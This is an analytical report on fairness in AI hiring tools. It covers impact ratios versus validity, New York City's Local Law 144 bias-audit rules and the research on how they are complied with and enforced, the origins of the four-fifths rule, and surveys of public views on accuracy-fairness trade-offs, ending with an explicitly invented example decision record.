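Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. The screen passes 600 from group A and 450 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.75. The employer interviews everyone who passed, plus 50 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group, without telling interviewers who had passed. In both groups, 60% of those who passed the screen succeed at interview. In group A, 20% of the sampled rejected applicants also succeed, which suggests that the screen turned away about 80 capable people. The estimate for group B has to come from group B's own sample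 of rejected applicants.

| | Group A | Group B, if 30% of sampled rejects succeed | Group B, if 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the screen | 600 | 450 | 450 |
| Passed and capable | 360 | 270 | 270 |
| Rejected but capable (estimate) | 80 | 165 | 55 |
| Share of capable people who passed | 82% | 62% | 83% |

If 30% succeed, the groups contain almost the same number of capable people, 440 and 435, and the screen is missing far more of them in group B. The employer should look for a better test. If 10% succeed, capable people in both groups have about the same chance of passing, so the screen meets Cole's definition of fairness despite the low impact ratio. The ratio is 0.75 in both cases, so the employer can't use it to tell which case applies.

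If 30% of a sample of 50 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%, so an employer may need to combine samples from several positions that use the same model.

To judge a system fully, an employer would need these records for each position:

- every applicant's group, score and model version, including those whom the screen rejected
- the qualifications that the job requires
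- the decision at each later step, and who made it
- job performance for those hired, from at least two sources
- results for a random sample of applicants below the cutoff
- scores for the same applicants from at least one alternative method

The last item addresses whether another method would predict performance equally well for the same applicants with a smaller gap, a question the pymetrics study had to leave open.

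## Carrying out required bias audits, and what they have changed

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested each tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results, including impact ratios. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023.

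Local Law 144 sets no passing threshold for audits. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ for employers, explains that the law does not require any particular action in response to audit results, although discrimination law still applies. An employer can therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. The law also does not require the audit to measure validity. A tool that scored applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1, so it could get better audit results than a well-designed test.

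### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

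An employer that combines a software score with an interview and a written exercise needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each. It doesn't need one if the score counts for 33%, the interview for 34% and the exercise for 33%, even though the software and the applicants are the same. Applicants can't see these weights, so they can't tell whether the law protects them.

The computer must also choose at least some of the inputs or their weights. A rule that a person wrote by hand, like the age cutoff alleged at iTutorGroup, falls outside the law. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts and analysed public comments on the draft rules. They point out that the definition excludes a model whose weights were set by a person, even if that person intended to discriminate. They also found that vendors had lobbied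 for narrower definitions. Civil society groups wanted to drop the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept it.

A tool needs an audit even if it only screens people early in the process. But the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so it doesn't cover software used to search a résumé database or choose whom to invite to apply. The law covers jobs located at a New York City office at least part of the time, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located in the city.

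### The auditor and the data

An auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may arrange an audit and give it to its customers, but each employer remains responsible for having one.

The audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and can pool these records from many employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the employers to have hired for similar jobs, so a pooled audit can easily miss disparities within individual positions.

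If there isn't enough historical data for what the rule calls a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP hasn't set a standard of statistical significance or any requirements for test data. The published summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law's categories come from the federal EEO-1 workforce report, which the EEOC has voted to end, so the city may eventually have to define them itself.

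The rule includes an example audit in which 52% of White and 44% of Black applicants pass, a ratio of 0.84. With 797 White and 390 Black applicants, a two-proportion test gives a *z* of 2.6, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The rule doesn't require the auditor to calculate or report this statistic. A reader who knew only the four-fifths rule would probably see no reason to investigate, because the ratio is above 0.8.

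For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An earlier draft of the rule compared average scores, which would have made the ratio between groups depend on the scoring scale. Averages of 60 and 50 give a ratio of 0.83, but adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.94 without changing anyone's rank.

The median avoids that problem, but few employers use it as their cutoff. If two groups of equal size have a *d* of 0.25, about 55% of one and 45% of the other score above the median, and the audit reports a ratio of 0.82. If an employer instead sets its interview cutoff so that only 10% of the higher-scoring group passes, the same scores give a ratio of about 0.63.

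Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report its size and its selection or scoring rate. They also leave out people whose race or sex is unknown and report only their number. They can't infer race or sex from names or photographs, which the HireVue researchers did in their study of teaching applicants. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability, so an audit could comply without revealing anything about the age discrimination alleged in the Workday case.

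### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit's date, its data source, the number of people with unknown race or sex, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for every category. It must also post the date it began using the tool. It must keep this information in the employment section of its website, or behind a clearly labelled link there, until at least six months after it last uses the tool.

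Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and the notice must name the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses. A general statement on the careers page is enough, so an applicant may never see the notice.

The notice must also tell candidates how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note, calls this a right to opt out, which overstates it. The rule says the employer doesn't have to provide an alternative, though other laws, such as those on disability, may require one.

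A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so one continuing violation could cost up to about $547,500 a year. Missing notices count separately, which could raise the total. The law preserves any right applicants already have to sue but doesn't create a new one.

The city doesn't appear to have amended these requirements in 2026. In August, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still pointed employers to the 2021 law and the existing rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but places no new duties on private employers.

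### What other laws require

Most of the newer laws require notice or ban discrimination instead of requiring a published audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) compares New York's law with those of Illinois and Connecticut. The table adds California's employment regulations.

| Place | In force | Independent bias audit | Notice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
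| New York City, Local Law 144 | Since 2023 | Required every year | Required | Left to other laws |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Since January 2026 | Not required | Required, but the state has postponed the detailed rules | Bars AI use that has a discriminatory effect, and the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups |
| California, employment regulations | Since October 2025 | Not required | Not required by these regulations | Applies existing discrimination law to automated systems |
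| Connecticut, SB5 | From October 2027 | Not required | Required | Using a tool is no defence, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing |

California also expects employers to keep records from these systems for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing attention from the state's regulators.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required employers to assess their hiring systems for discrimination each year and to notify applicants. The state has since delayed it, so employers can't rely on the original text or its February 2026 start date.

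The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. The provider must manage risks, keep technical records and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the employer must arrange human oversight and inform applicants. These duties are closer to a validity requirement than anything in New York's law, but providers of hiring software generally assess their own compliance, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish impact ratios. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so employers should confirm the current date.

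### How many employers have published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search employers' websites as job seekers might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, along with large internship providers. It also included employers that the researchers knew from an earlier search for audits. The 5% rate for audit reports may therefore be higher than the rate among New York employers generally.

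These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use any covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have hidden the audit deep in its website, or paid for one and decided not to publish it. Outsiders can't tell whether such an employer is breaking the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

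Publication also helps job seekers less than one would expect from the numbers. The students often found no audit or notice after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages, and many mistook privacy notices or diversity statements for one. None of the audits explained enough for an ordinary applicant to decide whether to apply.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. These included audits from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some organisations had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have been lost if the researchers hadn't saved copies.

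The law made dozens of documents public, but they cover a small and probably unrepresentative part of the market. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had withdrawn a report containing ratios below 0.8, although the employer may just have stopped using the tool.

### What the published audits contain

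Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate below four-fifths of the White rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The 53% doesn't mean that half the tools are discriminatory, because chance alone will often produce a low ratio among the 14 combined categories of race and sex in the city's format. Suppose each category has 100 applicants and a true pass rate of 50%. The highest observed rate will typically be about 58% and the lowest about 42%, for a ratio of about 0.7, even though no group is at a disadvantage.

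Wright and colleagues seem to give a much more favourable picture. Only nine of the 386 ratios in their reports (about 2%) were below 0.8, although elsewhere they put the share above that threshold at 96%. Their results differ from Gerchick's partly because they count individual ratios, while Gerchick counts audits with at least one low ratio. An audit with one low ratio among 20 counts towards Gerchick's 53%, even though only 5% of its ratios are low. Gerchick's collection is also larger and covers another year.

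Neither study can show how common low ratios are among tools without a published audit. Several auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, which suggests that low ratios are more common among these tools than among those with a published audit.

The data behind the audits are often weak. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% didn't make the source clear. One audit used a random-number function to generate scores for fake applicants, and another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Ratios from such data don't measure how the tool treats real applicants.

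When employers pool their data, a reader usually can't tell how many of the applicants in a report applied to the company that posted it. Several employers that used HireVue's tools, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted reports with some identical results. This may be lawful, because the rule allows employers to share data.

The ratio can also mislead when being selected is bad for the applicant, as with some audited tools that flag suspected plagiarism. If such a tool flags 2% of men and 4% of women, the city's formula gives men a ratio of 0.5 and women a ratio of 1, which makes men look worse off. Gerchick and colleagues excluded these tools from their analysis of ratios. They also found that 54% of audits reported a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor always divides by the highest group's rate.

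Some companies drew conclusions that their audits couldn't support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version of the audit gave no group sizes. One auditor reported that tools passed its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on any standard.

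### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and a few audits had more people with missing data than with complete data. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If *n* people from a group are known to have applied, *s* of them passed, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must lie within these limits:

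*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to this group; the lower limit assumes they all failed, and the upper limit assumes they all passed. Dividing each limit by the published rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose 50 of 100 applicants from group A pass, 18 of 40 from group B pass, and another 20 applicants didn't give their group. The audit reports pass rates of 50% and 45%, a ratio of 0.90. The table keeps group A's rate at 50% and shows how the range for group B changes with what the reader assumes or knows about those 20 people.

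| Unknown applicants | Group B's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in the published audit | 45% | 0.90 |
| All 20 could belong to group B | 30% to 63% | 0.60 to 1.27 |
| 6 belong to group B, roughly its share of known applicants | 39% to 52% | 0.78 to 1.04 |
| Any of the 20 could belong to group B, but 10 passed and 10 failed | 36% to 56% | 0.72 to 1.12 |

The last row shows why Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the selection rate of the unknown applicants as well as their number. The employer already has that rate, and it narrows the range without anyone guessing a person's race.

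Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the first assumption is unlikely, but they also doubt the second, because people who withhold their race may differ from those who report it.

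### How auditors do the work

Many of the auditors that Groves and colleagues interviewed struggled to get data. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them. One auditor called the vendor the "adversarial" party. Others said confidentiality agreements between vendors and their customers had blocked access.

The rules also leave room for manipulation. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of a client's data that would produce excellent results. Auditors described using names to infer race and sex despite the ban. One auditor's client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were men, because half the population is.

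The auditors disagreed about what independence allows. Some helped clients prepare their data or advised them on reducing disparities, while others thought anyone who gives such advice can no longer judge the result. Several had worked for the same clients before. Some early audits were done by another department of the employer, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against employment relationships between auditor and employer. US law lists services that financial auditors cannot sell to the companies they audit, but New York's bias-audit rule has no similar list.

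### Enforcement by the city

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and city agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller concluded that this enforcement was ineffective. DCWP had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

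Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law. The comparison still suggests that DCWP's checks were superficial, but it does not cover employers that published no audit.

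The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants seldom know that a tool scored them or how much the employer relied on it. Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

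DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating the problems the Comptroller had found.

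Enforcement may become stricter under new leadership. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from November, the law firm WilmerHale expects the agency to be more aggressive under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is also working on a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers and consumers. These signs of intent don't show that the city has begun fining employers for missing or poor bias audits.

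### Effects on employers' tools and on who gets hired

Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, suggests that the law has affected which tools employers use. One of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said it used covered tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city had taken no enforcement action. Nobody has measured how common such avoidance is.

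An employer can also respond by keeping the software, giving its score slightly less weight than an interview, and concluding that it no longer needs an audit. This could be a meaningful change if recruiters had been following the score blindly, but it could also be a change only on paper, because a written weight doesn't determine how much recruiters rely on the score.

Published audits might also lead vendors to build tools with smaller gaps, but we can't tell from the reports whether they have. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from both 2023 and 2024 for 13 cases. Some of the later reports reused data from the same period as the earlier ones, and the reports generally didn't identify the version of the tool. A higher ratio in 2024 could come from a better model, different applicants or a different choice of data.

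None of these studies measures whether the law changed who gets hired. A researcher could compare the same employers' jobs in New York and in other cities, before and after July 2023. That would require data on hiring outcomes by race and sex in both places, which the law doesn't make employers publish. Even evidence that employers had abandoned the tools wouldn't show the effect on hiring, because the recruiters who replaced the software could select a more or less diverse group.

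### The case for required audits

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it makes employers look at their own results. Some clients described to Groves and colleagues had never collected data on race or sex and believed this made bias impossible. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the belief that they must have sent the wrong data. The audit also gave some companies their first single document explaining how their system worked, which let staff outside the technical team question the system.

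Wright and colleagues criticize the law, but they think it is most likely to change the industry by making vendors' customers pause to measure and discuss what their tools do. This benefit doesn't depend on job seekers finding or understanding the audit, but it is limited to employers that carry one out, and the narrow definition lets many avoid doing so.

Supporters can also point out that the criticisms rely on documents that the law made public. Before 2023, outsiders couldn't have discovered that an auditor had used random numbers or that several companies had posted the same results. One of the auditors called the law a "first pancake", which is expected to turn out badly but is necessary for making better ones. This is a fair defence of the first version, but it is a weaker reason to leave the rules unchanged now that two detailed studies and a state audit have identified specific faults.

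Several of those faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the city, which would keep permanent copies in one place. They also want each report to include the tool's version, results at the cutoffs employers actually use, and the range of results possible given the missing data. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight employers say they give it. This would close the largest loophole, but it would also require audits for some scores that recruiters barely use.

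The law's lack of a minimum impact ratio is harder to judge. Wright and colleagues suggest adding one, even an arbitrary one, because employers with low ratios currently have a reason to hide them and no duty under this law to improve them. But a fixed minimum would treat a valid test with a ratio of 0.75 more harshly than a useless one with a ratio of 0.95. It would also encourage developers to aim for the number, and employers that changed their formulas to reach it could face claims that they did so because of race. Disclosure without a minimum avoids these problems, but only if employers disclose enough to distinguish the valid test from the useless one.

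Fear of lawsuits may discourage honest disclosure more than the cost of an audit does. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence against it, while one that publishes nothing risks a small fine that the city may never impose. A legal safe harbour for employers that publish would encourage disclosure, but it could also deprive applicants of a remedy for real discrimination. Connecticut's approach is a possible compromise because it gives employers credit for testing without protecting them from claims.

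Applicants would also need to know how the software compares with human screening. A ratio of 0.75 for the software looks bad, but the same employer's recruiters might produce 0.6 when they screen by hand. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend that employers also report results for human screening.

Requiring the audits to test validity would be harder, because many employers have too few performance records for a useful study. The city could still require each report to include what the tool is meant to predict, the evidence that it does so, and whether that evidence comes from the employer's own jobs. Employers with no such evidence would have to disclose that alongside their impact ratios.

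## Deciding who sets the trade-off and when to revise it

New York's law requires employers to publish impact ratios but lets them decide which ratios are acceptable. In practice, several people each set part of the trade-off, often without knowing what the others chose.

The vendor usually makes the first decisions, as pymetrics did when it set its cutoff and the gap between groups it would tolerate. Its clients then chose which employees the model would treat as successful. An auditor can pool applications or test each position separately, and that choice can determine whether the results show adverse impact. Legislators and judges set the legal limits on these choices.

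| Decision | Who usually makes it | What an applicant in New York City can see |
|---|---|---|
| Default cutoff and tolerated gap | Vendor | Neither |
| Employees used as examples of success | Employer | Nothing, although the notice must name the traits the tool assesses |
| Final cutoff and the weight given to the score | Employer | Selection rates in the audit for some tools, but not the weight |
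| Positions and employers to pool | Auditor, with the employer and vendor | The data source, but usually not how many applicants came from this employer |
| Figures to report and adjustments to ban | Legislature and agencies | The full text |
| Whether a test is justified | Courts | The ruling, if somebody sues and the case doesn't settle |

Applicants can read the general rules, but they can't see most of the choices that determine their chances. They can't even see the audit unless the employer posts it.

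### How 80% became a design target

After *Griggs*, US employers had to justify tests that rejected a protected group at a substantially higher rate, but the Supreme Court hadn't said how much higher. Industrial psychologists estimated in the mid-1970s that only 200 to 300 people in the country were qualified and available to validate such tests, so employers needed to know which tests to examine first.

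California's Fair Employment Practices Commission appointed a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing in 1971 and published its guidelines in October 1972. The guidelines defined an adverse effect as requiring both a difference in rejection rates that was statistically significant at the 5% level and an acceptance rate for the protected group below 80% of the rate for everyone else. The definition included no reason for choosing 80%.

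The committee applied this check to the whole selection process and looked at individual tests only if the whole process failed. An employer whose process passed didn't have to validate anything. The committee also told employers to allow for special recruiting that had changed the applicant pool.

The 80% figure therefore began partly as a protection for employers. If 48 of 80 White applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants passed, the ratio of their pass rates would be 0.75, but California would have found no adverse effect because the gap could easily be due to chance. The Boston police drug tests would also have been exempt, no matter how strong the statistical evidence was, because their ratio was about 0.99.

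The federal office that oversaw government contractors endorsed the 80% rule in 1974, and four agencies put a modified version into the *Uniform Guidelines* in 1978. Under the new version, a ratio below 0.8 generally counted as evidence without a significance test. When numbers were small, agencies could still consider results from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere, under a provision quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). Raghavan and Kim note that the agencies called the ratio a "rule of thumb" for directing enforcement and said it was not meant for resolving individual complaints.

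But the guidelines also gave employers a reason to aim for the four-fifths ratio, because a process with no adverse impact needed no validity study, and such studies were expensive. Software developers later had another reason, because a program can calculate the ratio from two columns of data, group and result. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing and arithmetically straightforward, but with many ambiguities in its definition and use. Watkins and Chen (2024) describe how the ratio spread through toolkits for measuring algorithmic fairness, and the confusion that follows when developers bring it back into settings where the legal terms apply.

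Under the 1972 guidelines, a low ratio led to an investigation of whether the test was related to the job. A model trained to reach a ratio of 0.8 never triggers that investigation. Raghavan and Kim point out that developers have information during development that a court won't have later, so developers could test for more than this one ratio.

### What people choose when the goals conflict

The most direct evidence comes from outside hiring. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, asked 1,975 US adults to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or healthcare. One did not use group membership and was more accurate, but it misclassified members of a disadvantaged group more often than other people. The other reduced that gap but was less accurate. Each person made 12 choices,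 with different numbers each time.

Participants chose the equal-impact algorithm 53.5% of the time. A follow-up with 594 people covered only lending decisions and gave them concrete counts, such as 25 of every 100 qualified women and 5 of every 100 qualified men being wrongly refused a loan. The table shows how often people in each experiment chose equal impact, averaged over gaps of different sizes. The follow-up figures are model estimates.

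| Accuracy given up | First experiment | Lending follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | Not tested | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | Not tested | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | Excluded because of a survey error |

In the follow-up, support also rose with the gap between the groups' wrong-denial rates, from 29% when the gap was 4 percentage points to 73% when it was 20. Most people therefore seem to weigh the two goals against each other, and researchers would miss this if they asked only whether people favour fairness or accuracy.

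When the employer in the earlier example drops its ability test and keeps only the interview, validity falls from 0.47 to 0.42. If half of all applicants pass and half would perform above the median, the share of correct decisions falls from about 65.6% to 63.8%. Most participants in the lending follow-up accepted the smallest loss they were shown, which was close to this one. The comparison is rough because dropping the test narrows the gap without closing it.

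Participants chose equal impact 53.5% of the time overall, but the rate differed sharply by political affiliation. Mourali and colleagues estimated it at 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. It was 62% for women and 49% for men, and 66% for Black and 54% for White participants. The algorithm the company already used barely affected the choice, so vendors' defaults may last because nobody asks about them rather than because people prefer them.

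Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked people about this trade-off in hiring. They divided 777 US participants among four settings and two sets of questions, so probably about 100 people answered the hiring version. The choices ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that had no favouritism but was highly incorrect. In hiring, 68% chose one of the two more accurate options. Hiring was the only one of the four settings in which no option was a statistically clear favourite.

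This result doesn't transfer easily to race or sex. Brunettes have no comparable history of exclusion from work, and removing the bias completely meant accepting very poor predictions. Some participants also thought favouring one group was less harmful than marginalising another, but in hiring, favouring some applicants takes places from others.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, left accuracy out of the question. They had 598 US participants rate a hiring algorithm that treated equally qualified people alike, prioritised historically marginalised groups, prioritised privileged groups, or came with no description of how it treated groups. Equal treatment got the best ratings on average, and people of every political leaning viewed it favourably. Liberals rated prioritising marginalised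 groups about as highly, while conservatives rated it as poorly as prioritising privileged groups. Ratings didn't differ detectably by participants' race. Telling people that hiring was systematically unjust had no measurable effect on their ratings.

A smaller survey supports the same conclusion. In *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) surveyed 51 people using 12 plain statements based on six definitions of fairness. Respondents broadly supported leaving out sensitive attributes and equalising error rates, but they disagreed about equal pass rates when the groups' success rates differ.

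Preferences also vary between countries. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States. One of the three scenarios described a company hiring salespeople and asked which fairness definition suited it best. Across all three, French respondents leaned towards selecting equal numbers from each group, and Japanese and US respondents towards equal opportunity. Chinese respondents chose equalised odds most often, though their answers depended more on the scenario. Differences between men and women were small.

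The differences between countries are less certain than the sample size suggests. Only 1,533 of the 4,000 people answered at least four of the eight comprehension questions correctly, and 241 of those were in France. If every question had four options, as the published examples do, about 11% of people guessing at random would get at least four right. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that French respondents may have chosen equal numbers because that definition was the easiest to understand or came first.

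People's judgments of fairness can also depend on their role in the hiring process. In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues asked 114 people to recommend an algorithm for hiring workers to label photographs of dogs. These participants overwhelmingly recommended the most accurate algorithm and tended to judge it the fairest, even though it used parents' income and occupation. Another 1,404 people believed that such an algorithm had decided whether to hire them. Those hired were largely indifferent to the method, while people whose eyesight, age or background counted against them tended to object more to its use. The experiment left out race and sex.

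Job seekers also care about who decides and what they can do after a rejection. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 US job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. Human involvement made a system about 27 percentage points more likely to be chosen, nearly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants. A right to appeal added 16 points and an independent bias audit added 7. Participants weren't told whether the errors fell more heavily on one group, so the audit's smaller effect doesn't mean that they are indifferent to group outcomes.

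### Choosing a value under disagreement

Some of this disagreement is about what fairness means, and more data on impact ratios won't settle it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats fairness as a contested construct, meaning something nobody can observe directly and people understand in different ways. To measure it, a developer has to choose one understanding and turn it into a formula. The formula looks definite even though people still disagree about the concept.

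They propose testing such a measure the way social scientists test measures of intelligence or poverty. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises several of their checks, including whether the measure covers every relevant part of the concept, agrees with other measures of it and gives stable results. The impact ratio does poorly on all three, because it doesn't account for whether rejected people could do the job, changes when positions are pooled and is unstable in small samples. These weaknesses are reasons to use it only as a warning, but they don't settle which idea of fairness an employer should adopt.

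Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task for theorists is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. He considers three approaches: looking for values that different moral traditions already share, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and combining people's actual views through methods such as voting.

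People agree that hiring should not favour privileged groups, and probably that it should not use irrelevant inputs, but the surveys show that they disagree about the trade-off itself. Estornell's results suggest that hiding people's positions from them could help. An employer could ask panel members to choose a rule before telling them whether they will be a strong applicant, a weak one, a manager or a customer. This would reduce the influence of self-interest, though people could still disagree about how much representation is worth.

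A more basic problem with voting is that it can hide real conflicts of value. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which is about AI systems that talk with users, argues that aggregation should leave such conflicts visible. Mourali's 53.5%, for example, resembles mild indifference but combines two parties with opposite preferences. A majority can also choose a rule whose burdens fall mainly on other people.

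Leaving the choice to stakeholders also raises practical difficulties. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* points out that job seekers, companies, recruiters and agencies have different interests. Future applicants can't take part in the decision. Many people also struggle with the fairness definitions or apply them inconsistently. In Sasaki's survey, only 44% of US respondents chose the same definition for hiring salespeople and for giving employees an award, although both questions compared men and women on sales.

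Experts understand the formulas better, but their knowledge doesn't entitle them to choose the value. A psychologist can estimate that narrowing the gap would reduce validity by 0.02. Whether the employer should accept that loss depends on how much it should value each goal, and psychologists have no special authority on that. Experts also have interests of their own, especially when a vendor employs them. Once they put their answer into code, other people may mistake it for a technical result, as happened with the committee's 80%.

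A reasonable division of work is for experts to estimate the available trade-offs, lawyers to rule out the unlawful ones, and applicants and employees to comment on the rest. A named manager should then choose one and give reasons. The choice may still be wrong, but people who disagree will know whom to challenge and on what grounds.

### A model record for one job

The record below shows how an employer could write down such a decision. **The company, people, dates and figures are invented.** "Capable" means able to reach a work-quality score of 3.5, which about 50% of White applicants and 44% of Black applicants would do.

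| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Claims handler at Northmere Insurance, US; about 900 applications a year, including 600 from White and 200 from Black applicants |
| Criterion | Quality of completed claims after 12 months, rated by two supervisors and checked against the share of claims reopened |
| Evidence | Study of 400 current handlers; validity 0.43 for the chosen model; no detectable predictive bias, but the study could have missed a modest one |
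| Fairness definition | One formula and cutoff for everybody; among models that predict about equally well, use the one that brings capable applicants' chances of passing closest together across groups |
| Accepted trade-off | Model B (*r* = 0.43, Black–White *d* = 0.30) instead of Model A (*r* = 0.45, *d* = 0.50); Model C (*r* = 0.38, *d* = 0.20) refused |
| Expected result | 40% of White and 29% of Black applicants pass, a ratio of 0.73; 54% and 43% of capable applicants pass, compared with 54% and 35% under Model A |
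| Unit of measurement | This position only, one model version, 12 months of applications, each selection step separately |
| Approval | Head of claims, March 2026, after advice from a psychologist, a lawyer and a panel of 12 recent applicants, half of them rejected |
| Recorded dissent | Three panel members wanted equal pass rates; the deputy head of claims wanted Model A |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new study puts validity below 0.35; 45 or fewer of 200 Black applicants pass; an outside auditor can't reproduce the results; the vendor changes the model; the job or cutoff changes; the relevant law changes |
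| Expiry | March 2027, even if none of these events occurs |

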